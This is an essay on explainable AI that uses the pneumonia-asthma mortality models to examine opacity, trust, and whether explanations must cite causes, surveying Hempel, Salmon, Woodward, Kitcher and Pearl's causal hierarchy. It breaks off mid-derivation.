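# Interpretability, trust and causal understanding in predictive models

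## What is at issue when a model predicts well but cannot be explained?

A predictive model is a function, fitted to data, that uses what people know about a case to estimate something they do not know, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will survive. Some of these models predict accurately even though nobody, including their makers, can say why they give the outputs they do. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make models or their outputs understandable to people. Philosophers, computer scientists and doctors disagree about whether anyone should rely on a model that lacks an explanation, what an explanation would add, and whether it must reflect causes to count as one. They often return to a set of American hospital records from the late 1980s.

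### The pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which saves money and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. They had records of 14,199 adults who had caught pneumonia outside hospital and then been admitted to one of 78 hospitals in 23 states. About 11 per cent of them died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight kinds of model that the team fitted to 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. Clinicians chose 46 findings as inputs, including age, a history of asthma, blood chemistry and chest X-ray results. The methods included logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the findings into a probability, and neural networks, which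 pass the findings through many small connected calculations whose weights the computer adjusts during training.

Another of the eight methods learned rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used one program to generate many rules of the form "if these findings, then low risk" and another to choose the subset with the lowest misclassification cost. One of the published rules assigns low risk to patients under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood. The asthma rule became known through a later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. The paper reports that, on one of the pneumonia datasets, the rule learner learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients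 in general.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well enough to lower their death rate below that of the rest. This explanation comes from clinical knowledge rather than from any of the models, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who retells the case in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), prefaces the explanation with "presumably".

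Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner and the logistic regression learned the asthma rule, and that a model of their own learned it again twenty years later. Some retellings say the neural network learned it, but they only inferred this, reasoning that if the less accurate rule learner had found the pattern, the networks surely had too, though nobody could inspect the networks to check. The team knew several ways to fix how a network handled asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they shelved the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received vigorous treatment, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective against pneumonia. So the team went forward with logistic regression, where correcting the asthma weight took one edit.

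The accuracy they gave up is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 patients the gap was only about 0.02, according to Caruana and colleagues. Their 2015 comparison on the same patients left out the old networks. Logistic regression scored 0.843, two opaque methods built from many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849, and their own readable model, an additive score with a separate curve for each finding, scored 0.858. Cooper and colleagues had used a different measure, the share of predicted survivors who died, and found all eight methods within one percentage point of each other over the range they examined.

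Whether a model predicts well depends on what it is used for. In the study by Ambrosino and colleagues, the most accurate rule set classified 89.9 per cent of test patients correctly by labelling nearly every patient low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The clinicians wanted no more than about one death per hundred patients labelled low-risk. The rule set that met this requirement labelled 35 per cent of patients low-risk and classified only 44.6 per cent of all patients correctly.

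### Error or correct forecast?

Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the hospital does with the score. Suppose it uses the score to decide whom to admit. An asthmatic patient gets a low score, goes home, and loses the intensive care that had made the score low. The arithmetic is simple. Write x for the findings at admission and t for the treatment that follows. A model that sees only x estimates an average over the treatments that patients with those findings in fact received:

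P(death | x) = Σₜ P(death | x, t) × P(t | x)

The last factor is how hospitals usually treat these patients. Suppose 95 per cent of asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5 per cent die, and the other 5 per cent go to an ordinary ward, where 25 per cent die. Their average death rate is 6 per cent, well below the 11 per cent for all patients, but it depends on most of them receiving intensive care. If a hospital acts on the 6 per cent figure and stops sending them there, their death rate will rise towards 25 per cent. Sending them home may be worse still, but the records can't be used to estimate how much worse because they include no patients treated at home.

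Ambrosino and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that a model fitted to inpatients had "in reality" learned to predict death in hospital, and that using it to choose patients for home treatment assumed that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often outside it. They planned to check this assumption, which fails badly for asthma, on data that included outpatients.

The same score can also forecast who will die if hospitals keep treating patients as they do now. The asthma rule is correct for that purpose, because asthmatic patients did die less often and a model with the opposite rule would forecast worse. A hospital could use such a forecast, for example, to find groups who do badly under standard care and may need more of it. The outcomes of all patients in the records, not just those with asthma, depend partly on treatment, so no score fitted to these outcomes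 measures how dangerous pneumonia would be if nobody treated it. If the records had included which treatment each patient received, even a simple model could have learned that asthma without intensive care is dangerous.

Defenders of opaque models conclude that the mistake was asking a question that could not be answered from the data, and that readability had little to do with it. They have a point, since the logistic regression and the additive model were both readable and both contained the rule. Still, the team noticed the problem because someone read a rule and found it absurd. Seeing why it would be wrong to act on the rule took medical knowledge that none of the models contained.

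### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Someone asking for an explanation here may want to know why the model gave an asthmatic patient a low score, which is a question about the model, or why asthmatic patients so often survived, which is a question about the world. With the additive model of Caruana and colleagues, a doctor can see exactly how much a history of asthma subtracts from the score. This is a complete explanation of the model, but it doesn't mention intensive care, because intensive care was not among the 46 findings.

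The paper warns against reading the curves as causes. Its models "accurately explain the predictions they make", but they rest on correlation, and adding or removing a finding and refitting the model could change the curves for the remaining findings. Lipton gives an example from a model of flu risk, where the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because doctors vaccinate the people most at risk. Each weight correctly describes the model that contains it, even though the effect of vaccination on people is the same in both cases.

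The demand that an explanation should "track causal structure" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can refer to the causes of the model's output or the causes of the disease. Causal structure is the pattern of which variables would change if someone changed others from outside, and software has such a pattern just as a disease does. Changing the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes", with everything else held fixed, lowers the model's risk score, but developing asthma would not lower the patient's actual risk. An explanation can therefore correctly identify the causes of the output and still mislead a doctor who reads it as a claim about the disease. Likewise, a correct account of how asthma affects the lungs does not help someone who needs to know what a neural network computed.

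Arguments about opaque models often confuse two senses of "cause". A critic says that a model "does not understand causes", meaning the causes of death, but then proposes a method that shows which inputs changed the score, which are causes of the model's output. People can bring the two closer together, but they need knowledge from outside the model. The Pittsburgh team, for example, considered changing the asthma weight from negative to positive so that asthma's effect on the output would match what doctors believed about its effect on patients' risk of death. The edit would make the model safer for deciding admissions, but probably slightly less accurate at predicting deaths under existing care.

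### What opacity is

The standard definition of opacity comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, who was writing about computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the steps that matter to whether its result deserves belief. Ignorance of a single relevant element is therefore enough to make a process opaque. The process is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible. Opacity is thus relative to a person, and what counts as relevant can also vary between people. One mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

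Humphreys argued that essential opacity was new to science, because until the 1940s nobody could automate the steps from a theory to its application so thoroughly that some of them became inaccessible to every human being. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) disputes this, arguing that people have long recognised processes in nature, in society and in their own minds whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not. For centuries, "sympathy" was a name for one such process. If so, opacity alone can hardly disqualify a source of predictions, because people rely on opaque processes whenever they use their own judgement. Most accounts attribute opacity to people's lack of skill, poor practice or the limits of the human mind, but Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulation and machine learning does not arise from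 these limitations.

Kathleen Creel, also a philosopher of science, thinks Humphreys puts too much weight on speed. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, she points out that every modern computer works too fast for a person to follow, but a programmer can read the code and the logs afterwards. A program's size and the way its small steps combine are greater obstacles. Checking each step of a long program could take longer than a human life. Even with a modest neural network, somebody could trace how every unit responds to a photograph, arrive at the correct label, and still not know why the network labels photographs as it does. Creel therefore asks what a skilled user doesn't know about a system, and sorts the answers into three groups.

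Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the general procedure a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Genetic programming tends to eliminate it. In this method, a computer assembles programs from a pool of fragments, tests them on a task, swaps and randomly alters parts of the best performers, and repeats. The resulting program may work well even though its procedure is too long and strange for anyone to state.

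Structural transparency is knowledge of how the written code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey understood the mathematics of their calculation, but when they implemented it with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about.

Run transparency is knowledge of a particular run of a program, on specific hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal that this has happened.

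A system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. Engineers who train a neural network know the training procedure and can print every weight, but they usually lack functional transparency about the procedure the network has learned. The asthma rule had the opposite problem. Anyone could read it, but readers lacked a fact about how the data had come about, and Creel puts such facts under run transparency. By her scheme, the pneumonia model was partly opaque, despite its plain-English rule, until someone asked what treatment the patients had received.

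### Reliance, trust and warrant

To rely on a model is to act as if its output were right, as a hospital does when it sends a patient home because of the model's score. Trust is usually thought to involve more. Some philosophers deny that a machine can be trusted at all, because trusting someone involves expecting her to take your dependence on her into account, out of goodwill or because she has made a commitment. If she lets you down, she has betrayed you, whereas a shelf that collapses under your books has only failed. A model has neither goodwill nor commitments, so on this view saying that you trust it is either imprecise or an indirect way of referring to the people who built and tested it.

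That argument may well be right about the word "trust", but someone at the hospital still has to decide whether to act on the score. For that decision, warranted trust means reliance justified by evidence that the model will do what its users rely on it to do. This definition does not require goodwill, but it does tie the warrant to a particular task. The pneumonia models show why the task matters. Their results on 4,352 test patients are good evidence that they can forecast deaths among people in hospital, but no evidence that patients with low scores will be safe at home.

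Lipton finds several further meanings of trust in the machine-learning literature. If trust is simply confidence that a model will be accurate, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, people may feel more comfortable with a model they understand even when understanding it serves no purpose. Trust may also be a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which errors a model makes as well as how many. People lose nothing by deferring to a model that goes wrong only where they do too, but they still need to watch one that fails on cases they find easy.

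In a talk two years after the pneumonia paper, Caruana (2017) imagined a model fitted to the records of a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, and asked whether it would be safe to use. He answered with an emphatic no, because a human expert must first be able to understand and edit the model. The asthma case supports his answer more strongly than his remedy. Test patients drawn at random from the same hospitals had received the same care as the training patients, so a high score on them could not have exposed the problem. But reading the model may not have been the only way to find it. Some philosophers hold that evidence from testing a system in its intended use is sufficient, and Cooper and colleagues had called for careful validation, preferably in randomised trials. However, a trial of a network that had learned the asthma rule could have harmed asthmatic patients before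 anyone detected the problem, and Caruana and colleagues add that changing or randomising patients' care merely to collect cleaner training data is usually unethical.

### What people want from interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from input to output. Lipton argues that the word covers several different aims, and that many researchers call their models interpretable without saying which they mean. On his analysis, people ask for interpretability when accuracy on held-out data is a poor measure of what they want. A lender or a hospital that cared only about this accuracy would have no reason to ask for an interpretable model.

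Trust is the reason people most readily give for wanting to interpret a model. Scientists may instead be looking for causes, and hope that an association in a model, like the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest a hypothesis to test. People also worry about transfer, meaning whether a model will keep working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them. Lipton treats the pneumonia case as a problem of transfer. His image classifier, trained on pictures in which only basketballs are orange, is another example, since it would do well on similar pictures but fail when shown an orange. People also want information to help them make their own decisions, as when a diagnostic system points a doctor to similar past cases. In courts and hiring, they want to know whether a decision is fair, which accuracy does not measure.

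The properties supposed to serve these aims also differ. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Each of its parts may have a meaning that a person can state, even if the whole is too large to take in. Or the training method may come with a guarantee, such as a proof that it always reaches the same solution. Lipton calls these forms of transparency and distinguishes them from post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for an output. Human experts are interpretable only in the post hoc sense, because they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can inspect the workings of their brains. A weighted sum of thousands of obscure variables may also be harder to follow than a compact network, which makes the familiar claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not look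 less secure.

A model can meet one aim, such as being easy to understand, and still fail at another, such as resisting manipulation. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has cited interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression. The factors in those scores are easy to understand, but some are also easy to manipulate. A borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit without changing her spending, and if enough borrowers do so, the ratio stops predicting who will repay.

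## Does an explanation have to cite causes?

Whether a model that people can read also explains anything depends on what an explanation is. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, using examples such as planets, diseases and flagpoles rather than software. Most came to think that explaining an event means citing its causes, largely because of cases in which one thing predicts another well without explaining it.

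### Explaining by deducing from laws

Carl Hempel argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and facts about the situation. He set out this view with Paul Oppenheim in 1948 and gave its fullest statement in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). The premises must be true, and the deduction must fail without the law. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deducing it from Newton's laws and the masses, earlier positions and velocities of Mars and the sun. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure can likewise explain why a particular heated gas expanded. An accidental regularity, such as every member of a school board being bald, does not explain why any one member is bald.

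Some laws give only probabilities, so Hempel added statistical explanations, in which the law makes the event highly likely. If penicillin usually cures a strep infection, taking it explains why a patient recovered. In every case the explanation shows that the event was to be expected. On Hempel's view, explanation and prediction therefore have the same ingredients and differ mainly in whether people already know that the event has happened. If this were right, an accurate predictive model would lack only the laws needed for an explanation.

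The counterexamples drive the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the best known of them. A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, and the laws of optics give

s = h / tan θ

Anyone who knows the pole's height and the sun's angle can deduce the length of the shadow, and this deduction seems to explain the length. But the same equation gives h = s × tan θ, so by Hempel's rules the shadow explains the height of the pole. Measuring the shadow is a good way to find out how tall the pole is, but nobody thinks the pole is that tall because of its shadow. Similarly, a falling barometer reading reliably precedes a storm without explaining it, because a drop in air pressure produces both.

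A valid deduction from true premises can also fail to explain its conclusion because it cites an irrelevant fact. Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

Salmon concluded that an explanation must cite causes. Hempel had been unwilling to start from causation, which he thought needed explaining itself, and Salmon at first hoped to define it through statistics. On his early account, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B in a population A if

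P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A)

This rules out the pills as an explanation, since a man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them. But it does not establish which variables influence which. If air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the storm, the three variables show the same pattern of statistical dependence as they would if the barometer reading affected the pressure and the pressure affected the storm. We therefore cannot distinguish the two arrangements from these dependencies alone, however many observations we collect.

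### Woodward's what-if questions

According to the philosopher of science James Woodward, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The idea of an intervention comes from controlled experiments. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) quotes Woodward's four conditions for an intervention on C. It must cause C to take some value, override everything else that normally determines C, affect E only through C, and not be correlated with any cause of E that bypasses C.

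A person who pushes the barometer's needle down by hand meets all four conditions, but no storm follows. If the needle falls by itself, that is not an intervention, because the drop in pressure that moves it also brings the storm. Similarly, adding a metre to the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by holding up a second object does not change the pole's height.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation, E = f(C), that would continue to hold under at least some interventions on C. It must also include the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows. Together these must show how E would have differed if C had been different, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

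A generalisation can explain without being a universal law. Under Hooke's law, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched, F = −kX. This stops being true once the spring is overstretched, but within its range the law correctly describes what would happen if the spring were stretched by different amounts, so it can explain the spring's behaviour.

One explanation is deeper than another if it answers more what-if questions about the same outcome. Galileo's law v = gt gives the speed of a falling body after any length of time. Newton's law of gravitation also shows how the speed would differ if the Earth were heavier or the body started much further away, so it explains the fall more deeply. An explanation does not become deeper just by covering more kinds of case. A statement that combined Galileo's law with Boyle's law about gases would apply to more things than either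 law, but it would contain no more information about what the pressure of a gas depends on than Boyle's law alone.

Another group of philosophers, the new mechanists, think an explanation needs more than such dependence. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery, and Woodward would count that causal information as explanatory. For a mechanist such as Carl Craver, a good explanation also identifies the parts that produce the effect, what each does, and how they are organised in space and time. To explain a nerve impulse, for example, a biologist describes the cell membrane, the channels in it, the ions on either side and the order in which the channels open and close. Craver calls the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because they gave the channels a role without specifying the molecules that open and close them.

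But more detail does not always make an explanation better. For example, each carcinogen in tobacco smoke accounts for only some cases of lung cancer, while smoking accounts for most cases and is what doctors try to prevent.

### Explanations that seem to cite no causes

In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler showed why nobody could walk through the city of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through a part of the city, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. Every part except those where she starts and finishes must therefore have an even number of bridges, but all four parts of Königsberg had an odd number. This explanation doesn't depend on what the bridges were made of or which way the walker turned.

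Marc Lange's example is even simpler. A mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children because 23 is not divisible by three. Her failure is an event, but a fact of arithmetic explains it, and no event could have changed that fact.

There are harder cases in physics. Magnets and fluids are made of very different things, but they behave in much the same way near their critical points, where a magnet loses its magnetism or the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Physicists account for this with a calculation that discards microscopic details in stages. The calculation shows that these details don't affect the shared behaviour, which depends on features such as symmetry and the number of spatial dimensions. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that highly simplified "minimal models" explain in this way, because scientists can show that the details they omit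 are irrelevant, and not because the models represent the causes accurately.

Michael Strevens thinks all explanation is causal, so he would not accept these as exceptions. In his account, an explanation of an event starts with every physical influence on it and drops each detail that made no difference to whether the event occurred. What remains can be very abstract and still describe causes. He reads the layout of the bridges as information about which physical movements are possible in the city. This kind of reading is plausible for Königsberg but less so for the strawberries, because the indivisibility of 23 does not seem to be a fact about how any structure affects a causal process.

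Philip Kitcher questioned the priority of causes more generally. In his view, scientists explain by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, and patterns count for more when they place tighter limits on the arguments that fit them. His account of why a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height does not mention causes. People already explain the sizes of objects by how the objects were made and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and using only that pattern would leave out objects that cast no shadow. Kitcher held that judgements about causes come from this search for unity rather than guiding it.

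Eric Barnes found a case that the proposal cannot handle. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to calculate the planets' past positions from their future ones as easily as the reverse, using the same patterns. Unification therefore gives no reason to say that the past explains the future rather than the future the past, and the flagpole example showed that an account of explanation must give one.

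Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that its merits depend on who is asking and why. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one and not the one beside it, or why now and not yesterday. Van Fraassen thinks the context also determines what kind of fact is relevant, so in some contexts a shadow can explain a height. In his example, a builder chose a tower's height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length.

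Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow, an ordinary cause, explains the tower's height. They also objected that van Fraassen places no limit on what can count as relevant, so someone could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. He can answer that current science rules this out, but then he relies on science for most of what a theory of explanation was supposed to provide. His point about contrasts is easier to accept, and causal theorists can adopt it too. A borrower who asks why her credit score is low may mean lower than last year or lower than her neighbour's, and the two questions can have different answers.

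### Can what-if questions cover the mathematical cases?

Even when mathematics seems to explain some events, we can still answer what-if questions about them. If Königsberg had lost any one of its bridges, two parts of the city would have had an even number of bridges and the walk would have been possible. If the mother had had 24 strawberries, each child would have received eight.

Woodward distinguishes two ways such an explanation can fail to be causal. Sometimes nobody could intervene on the explanatory factor. For example, stable planetary orbits are possible in three dimensions but not in more, and no one can change the number of dimensions. In other cases, people can intervene on the factor, as when a city demolishes one of its bridges, but the link between the factor and the outcome is mathematically necessary.

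Several philosophers therefore still expect explanations to answer what-if questions, but no longer require the answers to describe causes. Reutlinger defends this position in *Does the Counterfactual Theory of Explanation Apply to Non-Causal Explanations in Metaphysics?*, arguing that both causal and non-causal explanations work by revealing how one thing depends on another. Minimal models fit this position reasonably well. The calculation shows that changing most microscopic details would make no difference, and it identifies the few features that do matter.

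On the looser account, we have to make sense of some odd questions, such as what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by three. Sam Baron and colleagues propose to answer them by considering impossible worlds, where false mathematical claims are true, and comparing how similar those worlds are to ours. This method is elaborate, and the bridge and strawberry examples don't need it, because the useful questions there are about the number of bridges or strawberries.

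The direction of dependence is a more serious problem. Anyone who knows that three children each received seven strawberries and two were left over can work out the original number, 3 × 7 + 2 = 23. Defenders of the account say that the starting conditions fix the result but not the reverse. Lange replies that once enough details are filled in, the dependence often runs both ways, even in causal cases. If the stone had not been thrown, the window would not have broken, and if the window had not broken, that would most likely be because nobody threw the stone.

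Woodward's original account can handle the window, because intervening to keep it whole, say by fitting a steel shutter, does not stop the throw. Interventions determine the direction of explanation in that account. An account without them can still use what-if questions to cover the mathematical cases, but it needs another way to determine the direction. That way may vary from case to case, since Ross and Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that the bridges and the strawberries may require different analyses.

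### What understanding adds

An explanation can be correct even if the listener doesn't understand it. Hempel and Salmon regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, of little interest to philosophy. More recent writers take understanding seriously but disagree about how far it can be separated from explanation.

Strevens holds that understanding something scientifically means grasping a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa agrees that understanding depends on explanation, and describes the grasp as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge. He also claims that a theory of how people know explanations captures everything of philosophical interest about scientific understanding. Henk de Regt also requires an explanation, but one based on a theory the scientists find intelligible. Intelligibility in his sense depends partly on the scientists' skills,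 such as seeing roughly what follows from a theory without doing the full calculation. The same theory may therefore give understanding to one group of scientists and not to another.

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, discussed in the previous section) argued that people can have the benefits of an explanation without having one. For example, someone who watches a mechanical model of the solar system may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, even if she can't put the reason into words. If explanations have to be statements, the viewer understands without having one. Someone who agrees with Strevens can answer that the viewer has grasped the explanation but can't express it, so part of this dispute is about whether an explanation must be something a person can say.

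A more substantial dispute is whether understanding has to be true. Philosophers call this requirement factivity, and nearly all accept it for explanations. Without it, the false theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston would count as an explanation of fire. Páez reports in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that opinion on understanding is more divided. Moderate factivists require only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin rejects even this. Scientists constantly use idealisations they know to be false, such as gases whose molecules have no size. She regards these "felicitous falsehoods" as an essential part of scientific understanding that later theories will not necessarily remove.

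Strevens answers examples of this kind by arguing that an idealisation is harmless when its false part concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. Scientists who get such a detail wrong on purpose, he adds, convey that it makes no difference. A teacher who treats molecules as points, for example, shows students that molecular size hardly matters for the pressure of a thin gas. This view preserves factivity for the claims that do the explaining and seems right for that example, though it is less clear whether it covers every useful falsehood. It still offers a way to test a simplified explanation of a predictive model, by checking whether the simplification is wrong only about things that do not affect the output.

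### Do the traditional accounts fit neural networks?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that many computer scientists confuse explanation with understanding when they assume that a model becomes less explainable as it becomes more complex. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and it agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time in testing and 90 per cent in a clinic.

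Erasmus and colleagues explain this network in four ways. The first follows Hempel's deductive account and deduces the classification from the numbers that encode the image, every weight in the network's 18 layers and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category. The second follows his statistical account and cites facts about the training procedure and the training images that make it probable that the network's outputs will be accurate. The third follows Salmon's later account, which traces causal processes and their interactions, and describes the operations of the layers and the signals that pass between them. The fourth follows the mechanists, who explain things by their parts and activities, and describes the nodes and what they do to their inputs.

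Adding more layers would make these explanations longer and harder to understand, but each would still be an explanation, just as a deduction with a million premises is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as the process that turns one explanation into another that people understand better.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a trained network instantiates a law, and add that this kind of deduction has little to do with what researchers in explainable AI do. The doubt about laws seems justified, because the weights describe a single network and retraining would change them. They are still better in one respect than the fact about the bald school board, since they determine what the network would do with any image, including images it will never receive.

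That would be enough for Woodward, because his generalisations need only hold under some interventions. Erasmus and colleagues set his account aside because it makes explanation depend partly on whether an account is "deeper or more satisfying". But Woodward measures depth by the number of what-if questions an explanation answers, which does not depend on how satisfied anyone feels. His account would have suited them better than Hempel's, which also allows irrelevant premises into an explanation. They accept this, and say that adding such premises to a sound deduction makes the explanation worse but still leaves it an explanation. If the standard is that low, however, the claim that every network is explainable will reassure few people.

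The result also depends on which four accounts were chosen. Kitcher's is not among them, and Prasetya's reply, *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, takes up unification. By Kitcher's standard, a single pattern of argument could cover every network if it left the weights blank, but it would place very few restrictions on the arguments that fit it. Including the weights would make the pattern much more restrictive, but each network would need its own.

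Páez denies that traditional explanations are available for opaque models. An explanation must be true, and in his view people lack the access to a network's workings needed to reach the truth about a particular output. He points out that developers introduce randomness into the selection of data and the training of networks. This randomness makes it hard to explain why a network has the weights it does, but it does not prevent anyone from deducing what those weights do to a given image, since an ordinary trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input.

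Páez is more convincing when he says, much as Creel does, that examining all the weights would not bring understanding of a particular output. The weights are also a problem for Woodward, because a complete list of them answers every what-if question about the output. By his measure, that list should be the deepest explanation available, although no one could use it. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object more generally that, on Woodward's account, the lowest-level explanation is always the best. Woodward replies that a coarser description may make the finer details irrelevant, as temperature and pressure often do for the positions of molecules. To apply this reply to a large network, someone would first have to find such a description.

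### Is the link from input to output causal?

Buijsman argues in his 2026 chapter that a model's inputs do not, strictly speaking, cause its output, though it seems natural to say they do. A trained network is a mathematical function, and functions do not cause anything. The electrical events in the computer running the network are causes, but people who ask why a model gave a certain output are rarely asking about those events. On this view, it was strictly a mistake to apply Woodward's causal account to machine learning, as David Watson and Luciano Floridi did in 2021 and Buijsman himself did in 2022.

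He finds support in the philosophy of software. Programmers distinguish a program from any machine that runs it, since the same program can run on many machines and a machine can execute it wrongly. This suggests the program is an abstract specification. If so, a hardware fault changes what happens on one computer without changing the model.

Buijsman nevertheless keeps nearly all of Woodward's framework. He removes the word "cause" from the four conditions on an intervention and finds that a change to an input can meet them. The change replaces the input's previous value, affects the output only through the function, and can leave everything else the same. Anyone can answer the what-if questions by running the model on the altered input. People can also ask why training produced this function and not another. For example, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with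 darker skin because their training data consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. Adding more darker-skinned faces greatly reduced the gap.

Because Buijsman's account does not rely on causes, it faces Lange's problem of direction, which is acute for predictive models. Some tools start from a desired output, such as an approved loan, and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Given a precise measure of "smallest", the input can also depend on the output. Buijsman answers that software has an order of execution, since any computer running the model must process the input before it can produce the output. He adds that changing the output by hand would not change the input.

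This answer works, but it bases the direction of explanation on the causal order of the machines that run the model. A supporter of Watson and Floridi could reasonably ask why causation should then be excluded from the explanation. Followers of Woodward can also call a computational explanation causal if it correctly describes how outputs vary under interventions on inputs. Schuster and Boge, however, find it strange to say that changing a model's assumptions "causes" its results to change, when the results may follow deductively from the assumptions.

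For most purposes the two readings give the same answers. Changing the asthma entry in a patient's record changes the score by the same amount whether the entry causes the low score or mathematically determines it. They give different answers when a computer malfunctions, because the cause of the output is then in the hardware, not the function.

Some facts about models do have explanations that are mathematical on any reading. Buijsman's example is a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about fair risk estimates. Suppose a test estimates each person's probability of carrying a disease that is more common in women than in men. One might want the estimates to be right on average for each sex, and also want carriers to receive the same average estimate whether they are men or women, and likewise for non-carriers. Let a be the average estimate for carriers and b the average for non-carriers.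 In a group where a proportion p are carriers, the average estimate is pa + (1 − p)b, and to be right on average it must equal p:

pa + (1 − p)b = p

This equation can hold for two different values of p, one for each sex, only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means the test is never wrong. Any imperfect test will therefore fail at least one of the three requirements, whatever data its developers collect and whatever kind of model they train.

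## When does good prediction depend on getting the causes right?

A barometer can forecast storms without causing them, as long as air pressure affects both its reading and the weather. A predictive model can likewise succeed by using variables that correlate with the outcome. But it may also need to reflect causes if, after training, conditions change, people act on one of the variables, or the forecast itself alters what people do.

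### Three kinds of question

A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable gets its value. Suppose that smoking damages the lungs and that damaged lungs make people cough. Write X₁ for how much a person smokes, Y for lung damage and X₂ for coughing, each measured as a distance above or below the average:

X₁ = U₁

Y = X₁ + U₂

X₂ = Y + U₃

The U terms stand for everything else that matters, such as genes or dust at work. In this example they are independent and follow bell curves, with variance 1 for U₁ and U₂ and 0.25 for U₃. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such models in general by their background variables, the variables the model determines, a function for each determined variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

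Each equation works in only one direction. A medicine that holds coughing at a chosen level replaces the equation for X₂ and leaves the other two unchanged, so in the model, as in reality, suppressing a cough does not heal the lungs.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, distinguishes three kinds of question. Observational questions are about how variables are associated. In the example, people who cough one unit more than average have on average 0.89 units more lung damage. Interventional questions are about what would happen if someone changed a variable. Pearl writes P(Y | do(X₂ = x)) for the distribution of lung damage when someone sets coughing to x, and in the example that distribution is the same for every x.

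A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a case that in fact went differently. If a woman's smoking is X₁ = 1 and her damage is Y = 3, her background must have contributed 2 units of damage, so her damage would have been 2 if she had smoked one unit less. The interventional question about people in general has a different answer, because a programme that brought everybody's smoking to 0 would bring average damage to 0.

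Records of who smokes, coughs and has damaged lungs cannot settle the interventional questions, because a quite different model fits them equally well:

X₂ = V₁

Y = (8/9)X₂ + V₂

X₁ = ½Y + V₃

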